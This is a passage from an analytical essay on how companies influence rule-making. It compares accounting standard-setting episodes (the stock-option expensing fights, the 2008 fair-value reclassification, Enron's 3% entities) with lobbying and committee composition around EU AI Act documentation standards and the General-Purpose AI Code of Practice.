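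Accounting has the same problem on a smaller scale. The five projects Hansen studied date from the IASB's early years, while about half of the answers Shields and colleagues studied came after the financial crisis began. A group's success in one period or on one subject does not reliably predict its success in others.

### The evidence on AI rules

Researchers can so far describe who supplies evidence to regulators on AI rules, but not whether that evidence changes the rules. Many of the US proposals and requests for information that Tran and colleagues studied had not yet led to a regulation, so there was no final text to compare with the comment letters.

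The researchers did find that commenters offered very different kinds of evidence. For comments of the same length, universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. If regulators gave most weight to published research, universities should have an advantage. The accounting evidence offers only limited support for expecting one, because a high-quality letter, as Hansen defines it, answers the board's questions in the board's own terms, and a company's lawyers can do that without citing research.

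Many commenters also cited their own work. 38 organisations, including charities, universities, companies and trade associations, accounted for 55% of these citations. Preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed, made up 64% of businesses' citations to their own research articles, compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations.

These citations could help later researchers trace influence. If an agency's final rule relies on a paper that only one company submitted, that is much stronger evidence of influence than a general similarity of views. Researchers would still need to check that the agency had not found the paper on its own.

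The full method needs a template with published drafts, letters from named organisations and a final text. The EU's forms come closest to meeting these requirements because the Code of Practice drafters released successive versions.

### What the letters leave out

A proposal can change a great deal before comment letters arrive, as the 1992 accounting draft shows. Earlier that year, the FASB had been close to proposing that companies report investments at market value and include every gain and loss in their profits. Banks objected that this would make their profits fluctuate. One board member changed his vote at the last minute, and the proposal lost its majority. The published draft was a compromise with the banks. It let companies report bonds at close to their original cost if they intended to hold them until they were repaid, and it kept many other gains and losses out of reported profits.

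Banks sent 297 of the 483 letters on the FASB's published draft, and 264 of them opposed it, but the FASB went ahead anyway. Schultz and Hollister conclude that opponents had their main effect before the draft came out, so comparing the draft with the final standard would miss that effect and make the banks appear to have lost.

Drafters can also soften a text without meeting anyone, because they expect opposition. If the staff writing an AI template leave out a field on failed safety tests because they assume developers will refuse it, no draft will contain the field and no company will need to write a letter against it. Agenda papers, early outlines and interviews with drafters are the best sources for finding such omissions, but even these may not reveal an idea that someone abandoned before writing it down.

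Procházka also points out that researchers can't observe every private meeting between lobbyists and standard setters or know what the two sides discussed. A company may also let a minor standard pass to save its influence for one that matters more, so a researcher should not code a silent company as neutral.

### The standard of proof for capture

Even an exact match between a company's request and the final text does not prove that the request changed the text. Daniel Carpenter argues in a 2013 book chapter, which Tran and colleagues cite, that agreement between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. The group may have asked for something that the drafters already planned, that other commenters also wanted, or that was simply a good idea.

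Suppose a draft template asks developers to list every safety test they started. One developer comments that the list should cover only completed tests, because unfinished ones produce meaningless results, and the final template says "completed tests". To show that the comment influenced the template, a researcher would want to know whether it came before the change, whether anyone else had made the same request, and whether the drafters' notes or the new wording can be traced to it. The case would be stronger if other commenters had argued for the original wording.

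Influence counts as capture only if the resulting change also works against the public interest. Here the narrower wording would let a developer stop a test that was going badly without reporting it. The drafters could have met the developer's objection differently, for example by asking for a list of abandoned tests with a reason for each. If someone proposed this and the drafters rejected it without explanation, the case for capture would be fairly strong. But if the drafters had settled on "completed tests" before the letter arrived, the match would show only that they and the developer agreed.

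## Pressure applied outside the open consultation

A company that fails to persuade the drafters can appeal to the people who control the drafters' money or legal authority. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC from 1993 to 2000, recalled in Frontline's interview *Arthur Levitt* (2002) that companies with a complaint used to go to the regulator first but now went straight to Congress. Researchers who read only comment letters will miss these appeals, which have produced some of the largest changes in accounting rules.

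### Stock options and the 1993 draft

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy the company's shares later at a price fixed when the option is granted. Under a US rule from 1972, a company recorded a cost only if that price was below the market price on the day of the grant. Companies usually set the two prices equal, so they recorded no cost. But investors pay cash for similar rights, because the share price may rise. The FASB therefore wanted companies to estimate an option's value when they granted it and record that value as a cost, like wages.

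The board took up the subject in 1984 and published an exposure draft in June 1993. Companies would have disclosed the cost in a footnote for three years and then deducted it from profit, as the FASB's chairman, Beresford (1994), explained in a letter to senators. Take an invented company that earns $50 million a year before counting options. It grants four million options worth $8 each in return for four years' work, which comes to $8 million a year. Ignoring tax, its accounts would look like this under each version of the rule:

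| Version | Reported profit | Where a reader finds the $8 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 rule | $50 million | Nowhere |
| 1993 draft, after three years | $42 million | Deducted from profit |
| 1995 standard, if the company kept the old method | $50 million | In a footnote to the annual accounts |
| 2004 standard | $42 million | Deducted from profit |

Opponents went to Congress before the board published its draft. By 29 June 1993, the day before publication, Senator Joseph Lieberman had introduced a bill directing the SEC to counter the board's plan, according to a memo by McCormick (1993), *S.1175 to overturn FASB's stock option ruling*. In November, with six weeks left for public comments, Lieberman's office (1993) called on the SEC to take over the issue and complained that the board was inviting comments on a question it had already treated as settled in testimony to a Senate subcommittee.

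The ordinary consultation also drew a large response. The SEC Historical Society's *"Worthless" Stock Options* reports that the board received more than 500 letters during its deliberations and that the six largest accounting firms jointly wrote to express concern. Employees in Silicon Valley held protest rallies, and a memo for one rally blamed "7 Bureaucrats" for threatening their options.

On 3 May 1994 the Senate voted on two amendments about the dispute, both to a bill on consumer credit reports. Senators first voted 94 to 2 for an amendment on protecting accounting principles (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 97*). In Beresford's account, it urged Congress not to damage the board's objectivity "by legislating accounting rules". They then voted 88 to 9 that the FASB should keep the existing treatment of stock options (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 98*). At least 82 of the 100 senators must have voted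 for both amendments. Both only expressed the Senate's opinion and had no legal force.

### The retreat and the return

Levitt remembered hundreds of chief executives coming to his office to ask him to stop the FASB. When the Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994, he feared a law that would end independent standard setting, and he urged the board to give up the proposal. He later called this probably his biggest mistake at the SEC, because he came to think such a law had been very unlikely. He placed the episode in the first months of the new Congress, but the board's record dates its decision to December 1994, before the new members took their seats.

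In the standard it published the following October, the FASB (1995) said it still believed that accounts would be more accurate if companies deducted the cost of options. It chose footnotes instead "to bring closure to the divisive debate", which it thought threatened the future of private standard setting. Two of the seven members dissented, arguing that controversy and threats were improper reasons for leaving a cost out of profit. They also objected that companies would not have to give the footnote figures in their quarterly reports.

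This is much better evidence of influence than a match between a letter and a final text, because the drafters themselves recorded that pressure had changed their decision. Some of the information survived in a footnote. An analyst with the annual report could find the $8 million there and subtract it, but a reader who looked only at reported profit would miss it. In April 1995, 400 companies petitioned against even the footnote, saying that no acceptable formula existed and that disclosure could harm them competitively, according to NCEO's *Companies Protest FASB Stock Option Proposal* (1995).

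After the corporate scandals of 2001 and 2002, prominent investors and politicians blamed stock options for encouraging executives to mislead shareholders. The FASB reopened the subject on 12 March 2003. Eight days later, two members of Congress from California introduced a bill that would have commissioned a three-year study and barred the SEC from recognising any new rule on expensing options during the study, as CFO reported. The bill attracted 111 sponsors but never left its subcommittee. A second bill would have limited expensing to options granted to a company's five highest-paid executives, and the House of Representatives passed it by 312 to 111 on 20 July 2004.

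The Senate never passed the bill. Richard Shelby, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, opposed it, and Treasury & Risk's *Can Congress Derail Options Expensing?* (2004) reported that observers did not expect the Senate to take it up. In December, FASB's *Share-Based Payment* (2004) made the deduction compulsory. By then about 750 listed companies had adopted the method or announced that they would, and the IASB had issued a similar rule.

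The FASB backed down after a nonbinding vote but held firm ten years later, even after the House had passed a bill. The size of the majority was a poor predictor of the result. The SEC's position probably mattered more, since its chairman advised the board to back down in 1994 and the agency supported the board throughout in 2004. The scandals and the companies that had already switched also made the old rule harder to defend.

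### Eight days in October 2008

Fair-value accounting records an asset at roughly the price it would fetch today. If a bank buys a bond for €100 and the price drops to €70, the bank reports a €30 loss, even if it has no plans to sell. During the 2008 financial crisis, banks and some regulators argued that panic prices exaggerated the losses. The losses also left banks with less capital to meet their regulatory requirements, which could push them to sell more assets and drive prices down further.

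US rules let banks move some assets out of the categories that used market prices, but the IASB's rules did not. European leaders complained that this put their banks at a disadvantage, and the change they wanted became EU law almost at once:

| October 2008 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7th | EU finance ministers ask for the change |
| 13th | The IASB publishes an amendment without an exposure draft |
| 14th | EFRAG, which advises the Commission on accounting standards, recommends the amendment without public consultation |
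| 15th | A committee of EU governments approves it unanimously, and the Commission adopts it |

The IASB's trustees had let the board suspend its normal procedure, according to a summary by the accounting firm KPMG in Philstar's *Reclassification of financial assets* (2008). EFRAG also had permission to skip consultation, according to its *IAS 39 and IFRS 7 Amendments*. In its press release, the IASB acknowledged that it was responding to EU leaders and asked for the amendment to be allowed "rapidly and without modification". The board may have feared that the EU, which need not adopt IASB standards, would otherwise write its own version. In a statement reposted by Mondo Visione, the Commission praised everyone involved for acting in "record time".

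The speed left little time to deal with objections. IAS Plus' *Reclassification of Financial Instruments Under IAS 39*, a report of the board's meeting, records an important one. US banks that moved an asset also had to follow US rules for measuring later losses on it, so copying the permission without those rules would not make the two systems equal, although equal treatment was the main argument for the change.

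IASB's *Reclassification of Financial Assets* shows that the amendment also applied retroactively, from 1 July 2008, more than three months before its publication. Suppose a bond was worth €90 on 1 July and €70 at the end of September. A bank that reclassified it at the July value could keep the €20 fall out of its profit for the quarter, even though the fall was already known.

Mazars' *Widespread use of the amendment to IAS 39* found that 11 of 12 European banks had used the change to reclassify assets, avoiding €13.5 billion of losses. They moved almost €111 billion out of the trading category and €190 billion out of the "available for sale" category. Twelve banks are too few to show how common the practice was across Europe. Outsiders could see what had happened because banks that moved assets had to make extra disclosures, as IAS Plus' *Amendments to IAS 39 & IFRS 7* explains.

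### A hearing in Washington

The FASB held out longer. On 3 October 2008, Congress passed a bank rescue law that let the SEC suspend fair-value accounting and ordered it to study the method's part in the crisis. The SEC concluded that the part had been small. Financial companies then lobbied harder, as Bischof, Daske and Sextroh (2018) recount in *Why Do Politicians Intervene in Accounting Regulation?*

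On 12 March 2009, a House subcommittee questioned the FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, and the SEC's acting chief accountant. The subcommittee's chairman warned that if they did not act, "Congress will have no other option than to act itself". Three weeks later, within the time one member had proposed at the hearing, the FASB relaxed its rules. Banks could use their own estimates to value more assets and had to record fewer lasting falls in value as losses. Bischof and colleagues explain that this softened the effect of the crisis on banks' reported earnings and capital, and cite several studies of market reactions that found a significant economic impact.

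The president of the American Bankers Association later took credit, saying "We worked that hearing" and describing how one member of Congress after another had told the FASB to fix the problem. His account alone would be weak evidence, because lobbyists have good reason to exaggerate their success. Together with the open threat and the timing, it makes it very likely that political pressure at least brought the change forward.

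Bischof and colleagues also tried to find out why politicians had joined the campaign. They collected public statements by 434 members of the House and compared them with the members' voting records and the donations they received from the industry. In all, 139 members took a public position, and almost all criticised fair-value accounting.

In autumn 2008, the critics were on average the most conservative members. Many saw looser accounting as a way to help banks without spending taxpayers' money, and 23 of them switched to supporting the rescue bill once it contained the clause on fair value. By spring 2009, Congress had already decided on the rescue, and ties to the financial industry explained much more of which members spoke up. The stock-option bills show a similar pattern. The second bill, which targeted top executives' pay, attracted members who were more liberal than the earlier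 supporters but had about equally strong ties to the affected companies.

The researchers conclude that politicians' principles matter when an accounting dispute is obviously linked to a public issue, while their industry ties matter most when the dispute is technical. Donations can't show any one politician's motive, because companies tend to give to people who already agree with them. Still, the finding is discouraging for AI templates. How developers count training compute is a technical question that politicians are unlikely to have campaigned on, so industry ties may matter more than principle to those who take an interest in it.

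### Recent cases in Europe

Companies sometimes ask for limits on who may see the answers to a template, rather than for changes to its fields. Europe's data centres must report their energy and water use, but a 2024 EU law bars the Commission and national governments from releasing the figures for individual sites. Technology companies had campaigned for this secrecy on business grounds, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use*. The Commission can publish only totals, such as the 20.7 terawatt-hours of electricity that Europe's data centres used in 2025.

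Operators still send in their answers, but people who live near a data centre can't look up how much water it uses, and independent experts can't spot an implausible figure. A researcher who compared only the lists of fields would miss this problem. In September 2026 the Dutch newsroom Lighthouse Reports filed a complaint under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. A compliance committee was due to rule in November on whether to admit the complaint.

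Lighthouse Reports also objects to the Commission's new rating label, which will grade data centres from A to G but leave out their total consumption. A ratio can stay the same while consumption grows. If a site uses 120 gigawatt-hours to deliver 100 to its computers, its ratio is 1.2. If it doubles in size and uses 240 to deliver 200, the ratio is still 1.2. An AI template would have the same weakness if it included the share of safety tests a model failed but not the number of tests.

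The EU's sustainability reporting rules are an example of a regulator reopening a template in a hurry. In February 2025 the Commission proposed an "omnibus", a package of amendments to several laws, which would reduce companies' duties to report on their social and environmental effects and to check their suppliers. Businesses and several governments had pressed for changes, and the United States was among the strongest opponents of the existing laws. Eight civil society groups complained to the EU Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies.

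In November 2025 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration by the Commission. According to Pacheco, in *EU Ombudsman says Commission guilty of maladministration in opening up climate laws*, the Commission had not adequately justified proposing the changes without a public consultation or an impact assessment, and had not fully explained why they were urgent. An impact assessment is particularly useful for a reporting template because it can record who relies on each field before anyone deletes it.

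The finding is about procedure, so it doesn't show that companies dictated the cuts. The same inquiry criticised how the Commission had prepared proposals on farming and people-smuggling, so officials evidently skip steps for many reasons.

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, so companies that build them have longer to prepare the documentation the Act requires. The delay does not remove any required fields, but officials go without the completed documents while it lasts.

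The amendment left the basic documentation duties for general-purpose models in place. But it removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, which was one way to extend the Model Documentation Form to developers that refuse to sign. The change benefits those developers, whether or not they lobbied for it.

Developers had also appealed to national leaders while the AI Act was still under negotiation. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, describes how the chief executives of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft flew to Europe for high-level meetings after ChatGPT appeared. France, Germany and Italy then opposed strict binding rules for general-purpose models and called for self-regulation. The final Act still included binding documentation duties, so the companies got at most part of what they wanted.

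### Warning signs

Threats to a regulator's budget or legal powers are the most serious sign of pressure, but they may never appear in a consultation file. In 2000, SEC chairman Arthur Levitt proposed to stop accounting firms from selling certain consulting services to companies whose accounts they audited. By his account, members of Congress told him privately that if he went ahead, someone would add a clause to the SEC's budget cutting off its funding, and others said that SEC staff would not get the same pay as employees of other financial regulators. The SEC gave way on computer consulting, which firms could continue to sell if their clients' audit committees knew about it.

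As with stock options, the regulator compromised by giving up the requirement that companies feared most and settling for disclosure. When an AI template suddenly replaces a firm requirement with a duty to describe or explain, it is worth checking what was happening to the regulator's budget and powers at the time. Bills that would freeze rule-making during a study, like the one on stock options in 2003, deserve attention even if they never pass. Bischof and colleagues found 49 bills since 1993 that proposed some alternative accounting treatment, which they regard as a lower bound on political involvement.

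Timing is easier to check. The FASB gave the public six months to comment on its 1993 draft and then held hearings, while the IASB allowed no time for comment in October 2008. A real emergency can justify a short consultation, so it matters whether officials documented the emergency and asked for comments afterwards. In AI regulation, cases to examine include US government pressure over the EU Code, some developers' refusal to sign it, and the late rewriting of state bills.

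Researchers can trace a secrecy clause by comparing the list of recipients in each draft to see when a restriction first appears. Opponents had a chance to object if the restriction was in the consultation draft, but if it was added after the consultation closed, the people who would have used the information may not have known they were about to lose it.

### The case for political control

The FASB's seven members were unelected, and a change in accounting rules can affect jobs and investment. Lieberman (1993) argued that the stock-option proposal would do great harm to the economy for very little gain in the quality of accounts. He pointed out that the FASB's own mission statement required it to issue a rule only when the expected benefits exceeded the costs. He had conceded that the board's approach "may be defensible" as accounting theory, but he objected to letting theory decide a question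 of public policy.

Beresford replied that the board had neither the mandate nor the competence to judge the wider economic effects of its rules. The reply helps Lieberman's case, because if the drafters can't weigh jobs against better accounts, someone else has to, and elected politicians have the strongest claim to do it.

Beresford also argued, more persuasively, that stock options cost shareholders something whether or not companies report it, so leaving the cost out of profit only withholds information from people who need it. Politicians who want to help young companies can give them tax relief, and those who want to help banks can relax capital requirements, while the accounts still show what options cost and what assets would sell for. Both policies would then be open to public debate. Beresford warned that earlier attempts to bend accounting rules for social and economic goals had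 done more harm than good, citing the special rules for US savings and loan institutions.

That argument is weaker when the information could do harm, as with test results that would help someone misuse an AI model. Restricting access may then be the only way to prevent it, and a legislature is entitled to decide who should see the results. It may also decide that a reporting field isn't worth the burden it imposes. But it can make these decisions in public. Anyone can look up how each senator voted on stock options in 1994. The threats to the SEC's budget in 2000 were made by telephone and in private meetings, so voters could not hold anyone responsible for them.

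## Checking who sits on the technical committees and who pays for them

A company has less need to threaten a standard setter when its own employees help write the rules. A researcher can look for this kind of influence by checking who employs the members of a technical committee, where they worked before, who funds the committee, what is in its minutes, and who can afford to attend.

### The 3% rule

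Small committees can decide important questions. In the 1990s, a US company could borrow through a separate legal entity and leave the debt out of its own accounts if an outside investor controlled the entity and had enough money at risk in it. For example, if the outside investor put $3 million into an entity with $100 million of assets and banks lent the other $97 million, the company could report none of that debt.

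The 3% figure came from interpretation work around 1990, when the FASB's Emerging Issues Task Force was discussing leases that used such entities. Most of its members held jobs at accounting firms and large companies while they served. SEC staff, who attended as observers, noted that practitioners in a working group regarded 3% as the minimum acceptable investment, and added that some deals would need more. Accountants came to treat the minimum as sufficient and applied it well beyond leases.

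The energy company Enron built several partnerships around this test. In 1997 one of them, Chewco, bought out Enron's partner in an investment fund for $383 million. To pass the test, it needed about $11.5 million from outsiders. Investigators for Enron's board found that a bank had lent nearly all of this money and had taken $6.6 million in cash as security. At most $4.9 million, or 1.3% of the price, was at risk. When Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001, including Chewco and the fund added $628 million to its reported debt for 2000.

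Enron broke the rule, but the low threshold had meant that the scheme needed little outside money. In 2003 the FASB adopted a new test that presumed any outside stake below 10% to be too small. For Chewco, 10% would have been $38 million. A list of the task force's members would have shown how many worked for firms with an interest in such deals, but not where the original threshold came from, because a working group and the SEC's observers had brought it to the task force.

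### The committee for AI Act standards

In Europe, the committee to check is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in 2021. It is writing harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems at the Commission's request. The European Commission lists Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the AI Act as the ones the standards should cover. Four of these deal directly with documentation:

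- Article 11: technical documentation for the officials who assess a system;
- Article 12: the logs that a system records automatically;
- Article 13: instructions for the organisations that use it;
- Article 17: the developer's quality management system, including its written procedures.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, describes JTC 21's standards in general as "procedure- and documentation-oriented".

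The standards are behind schedule. The Commission wanted them in 2025, but its officials reviewed all the drafts that February and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The draft on quality management reached public enquiry, the stage for outside comments, in October 2025. In February 2026 the Commission told the EU Ombudsman that it had not yet cited any of the standards in the EU's Official Journal, the step that gives them legal effect.

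These standards do not cover general-purpose models, but the same organisations, working under the same rules, may well write the standard that replaces the Code of Practice.

### Current employers

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members. The most detailed public estimate comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variants of "JTC21", added people whom other users' posts clearly described as members, and found a few more through sources such as conference profiles. They identified 143 people:

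| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55% of the listed members. The group could not confirm every membership, although several insiders thought the list looked accurate. The group saw no reason to expect some kinds of members to mention the committee online more than others, but consultants probably gain more from advertising such work than civil servants do.

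The list was also incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) gives the number of registered experts as more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the list omitted 57 of them, and the actual share from corporations and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%.

In the same response, the Commission accepted that industry still supplied most of the participants. A year later, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, according to a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. These statements could both be true, depending on how consultants are classified. If all 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had described themselves as independent, 62% of that sample would fall outside the corporate category. The questionnaire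 results are on a members-only platform, so outsiders can't check how the task group classified consultants or how many experts replied.

In the working groups, experts speak for themselves and their employers, but national standards bodies vote on the drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch committees that prepare national positions. Civil society had two of the 89 British seats. A multinational can join several of these committees through its local offices. One unnamed expert described hearing people from seven countries make very similar points, then realising that "they all have the same line manager".

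Even a complete list of committee members would not show who drafts a standard and who never attends. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text.

### Past employers

FASB members give up their previous jobs when they join the board, so a check on current employers would find nothing. *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting* (Allen and Ramanna, 2013) instead looks at where members worked immediately before joining. It covers all 39 people who served between 1973 and 2007, and compares the mix of members in office with 149 exposure drafts from those years.

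To judge the drafts, they used 908 comment letters from the largest audit firms. They scored how early each letter first raised the concern that a draft would make accounts less reliable:

score = 1 − (position of the first mention ÷ number of words in the letter)

A 1,000-word letter that raises a concern at word 100 scores 0.9, and a letter that never raises it scores 0. Allen and Ramanna used the same formula for mentions of greater relevance, where relevance means usefulness to people who base decisions on the accounts.

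Auditors saw the drafts as less reliable but more relevant when more board members came from investment banks and investment managers, partly because these members tended to propose fair-value accounting. A one-standard-deviation increase in their share of the board went with increases in the scores for lower reliability and greater relevance, each by nearly three-quarters of its average. However, the average score for lower reliability was only 0.07, and most letters raised no concern about reliability. The main result held when two research assistants rated the drafts instead.

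Former auditors made up about 40% of the board on average. Allen and Ramanna expected them to favour figures that auditors can verify, but found no such effect. In some tests, removing either of two members made the effect appear, so the result for auditors is fragile.

The result for finance held when any one member was removed from the analysis. But the board had no members from the financial industry until about the mid-1990s, and by 2007 people from the industry held nearly 30% of the seats. The industry grew over the same period, which could explain both the appointments and the new standards. Allen and Ramanna acknowledge that they can't rule out this explanation, or the possibility that special interests influenced who was appointed.

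The number of JTC 21 members with ties to large technology companies depends heavily on whether past employers are counted. Corporate Europe Observatory found 13 current employees of Microsoft, IBM, Google and Huawei, and as many as 11 former ones. Euronews (2025) reported at least three members from Google, apparently counting one current employee and two who had recently left. A former employee may share the old company's outlook or may have left because of it, so these ties are a reason to examine a member's proposals rather than assume what they will be. Career histories also don't show where members hope to work next.

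### Funding

Companies and accounting firms used to support both the FASB and the body behind the IASB with donations. In early 2001 Paul Volcker, who chaired the international body's trustees, asked Enron for $500,000 over five years. Enron's chief accounting officer wanted to know what the company would get in return. David Duncan, who led Enron's audit at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, emailed colleagues to ask whether a donation would bring "any formal or informal access to this process", such as meetings with the trustees.

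The email became public at a Senate hearing in February 2002, after Enron's collapse. Enron apparently never made the donation. The email is good evidence of what a potential donor hoped to buy, but not that the trustees would have provided it. Shields and colleagues' finding that the IASB's funders had more success with some objections is more worrying, although it may be partly because companies that can afford to donate can also afford to produce better letters.

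The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced donations to the FASB with a compulsory levy on listed companies, based on their market value. A company can no longer withhold money to punish the board or give more to win favour. But the SEC reviews the levy every year, so the board still depends on an agency that politicians can pressure. The levy also does nothing about the members of small committees whose employers pay their salaries.

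Experts in JTC 21 or their employers typically pay for travel and hotels. Consultants do not have to disclose publicly whom they represent, and Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that large companies pay them to speak in countries where the companies have no office. Undisclosed clients can also be a concern with consultants who work for the regulator, including those hired for the Code of Practice. The Commission previously used the consultancy EY to assess draft standards, although EY works for industry and takes part in JTC 21. Commission officials are assessing the AI standards themselves.

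Microsoft co-hosted a JTC 21 plenary meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November. The Commission said that national standards bodies take turns hosting and choose the venue, and that a university hosted the meeting after Dublin. A free meeting room is weak evidence of influence. A consultant who argued for a weaker record-keeping rule while secretly being paid by a developer would be a much bigger concern, but the public would be less likely to find out.

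### Minutes and the Ombudsman's case

Minutes can show who made a proposal. Researchers can trace the 3% figure because the task force's published record includes the SEC staff's remark about the working group. JTC 21 also keeps minutes, but only its members can see them. In 2025 the Commission cited data protection and copyright as the reasons for this, and said that anyone interested could apply to take part through a national body. Even the internal list of members gives only the national body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer.

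When members use information that is not in the official minutes, the code of conduct forbids them to reveal, without prior consent, who else takes part. Corporate Europe Observatory reports the ban without these limits. At least one member evidently read it broadly too, and told the organisation that the rules prevented any discussion of who was on the committee.

The group complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for how the standards bodies worked. She thought this was hard to reconcile with EU Court of Justice rulings that require the Commission to monitor the work in detail.

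The main dispute was about when a standard becomes law. The Court ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission argued that the ruling does not cover drafts and minutes because they have no legal effect, and that publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In an April 2026 letter, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho pointed out that the Court had not taken a position on minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission could legally require more openness.

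Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) credits the Commission with holding the standards bodies accountable, reviewing the substance of standards before approving them, and working to involve more of civil society. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. Her office announced the result two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*.

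She was judging the Commission's conduct, so her decision does not settle whether companies have too much influence in JTC 21.

CEN and CENELEC say they have done more than usual to inform the public, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter that has about 500 subscribers. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) carries a notice that it does not represent the official positions of the bodies it quotes, so it can't replace minutes. Anyone can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry, but by then the committee has chosen the structure and rejected the alternatives.

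Published minutes would still not show agreements that members reach before a meeting. Kris Shrishak, who took part in standard setting for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a large company would do best to send its strongest people to a few influential national committees first. Another expert described abstaining in a way that makes everyone else object, which the minutes would record only as an abstention.

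### Who can afford to attend

A committee that is open to everyone can still exclude people who lack the time or money. Taking part usually means paying a membership fee to a national body, travelling to meetings and reading many drafts. A member from one non-profit said it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

The EU helps four accredited organisations with these costs. For all their work on standards, not only AI, it gives them on average each year:

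| Organisation | Whom it represents | EU grant |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Smaller companies | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

The Commission says that EU funding covers most of these organisations' costs. Corporate Europe Observatory says the money is often insufficient and is tiny compared with the resources of large technology companies. Both can be true, since an organisation whose costs are covered can still have far fewer people to send than those companies do. None of the four organisations has a vote on the drafts.

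They have nevertheless gained some important positions. Small Business Standards leads the working group for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance, so a list of organisations with a seat would wrongly make all four look equally active.

Much of the text also starts at ISO and IEC, the global standards organisations. More than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 were highly similar to theirs. The four European organisations have no automatic right to attend ISO and IEC meetings, and attending would roughly double the resources they need. Corporate employees edited six of the seven global standards for which the researchers found a named editor. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to speed up European standard setting and give smaller companies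 more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

### From membership to outcome

A high industry share may reflect where the expertise is, as in the thin political markets that Ramanna describes. The Commission made a similar argument when it rejected extending its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21. It argued that the rules would exclude AI developers' staff, and the committee would lose their technical knowledge.

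Company experts also disagree. More than half of the corporate members whom Corporate Europe Observatory identified worked for European companies, in industries ranging from telecoms to medical devices. A multinational saves money if Europe copies a global standard, but a company that sells only in Europe gains much less. Former auditors were a large group on the FASB and shared a professional background, but Allen and Ramanna found no common effect on the drafts. The number of corporate seats is therefore a poor guide to how a vote will go.

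A dispute over quality management shows how much influence a company can gain from a strong position on the committee. A Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001, a global standard for how organisations manage AI, was also the editor of JTC 21's work on the subject. An expert who sat on both committees said that large technology companies and the United States pushed hard for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001.

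They did not succeed. JTC 21 agreed to review the text line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the Commission ruled that the global standard did not meet the Act's requirements. One reason was that the standard defines risk by its effect on the organisation, while the Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the global definition, a developer could have weighed harm to people against its own lost profit and still filled in its risk records correctly.

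The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some people who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that large companies wanted the delay, but they offered no proof, and the companies' preference for a single global standard explains the dispute equally well. The case is also unusual because the Commission intervened. Officials are much less likely to notice a small change to the wording of a log entry, so an editor's choice there may go unchallenged.

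To test whether company experts follow their employers' interests, a researcher would need to compare what each expert proposed with what the committee adopted. Only insiders can do that while JTC 21's minutes are closed. But Shrishak said that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, and companies respond by submitting their internal policies. If a company has published its policy, an outsider can search the public-enquiry draft for the same wording.

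## How the EU Code of Practice was negotiated

In JTC 21, company employees can draft the text themselves. The AI Office instead had independent experts draft the Code of Practice, so companies had to persuade those experts or appeal to a higher authority. Because the Code is voluntary, developers could also refuse to sign a text they disliked, a power that committee members lack.

The drafters had a lot to decide because, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, legislators added general-purpose AI to the AI Act late and left the provisions fairly vague.

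### The timetable

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024 and sorted them into four working groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It chose the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had put themselves forward. These 13 people wrote three public drafts and then the final text.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary with nearly 1,000 participants |
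| 23 October | First workshop for developers |
| November | First draft |
| 19 December | Second draft |
| Weeks of 13 and 20 January 2025 | Working groups meet, then developers |
| 11 March | Third draft |
| Weeks of 17 and 24 March | Working groups meet, then developers |
| 10 July | Final text |

In both 2025 rounds, developers met the chairs the week after the working groups did, so they could respond to points that other participants had raised. Those participants had no later meeting in which to reply except a plenary for everyone. The working group meetings also began less than a week after the third draft came out.

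### Access for developers and for everyone else

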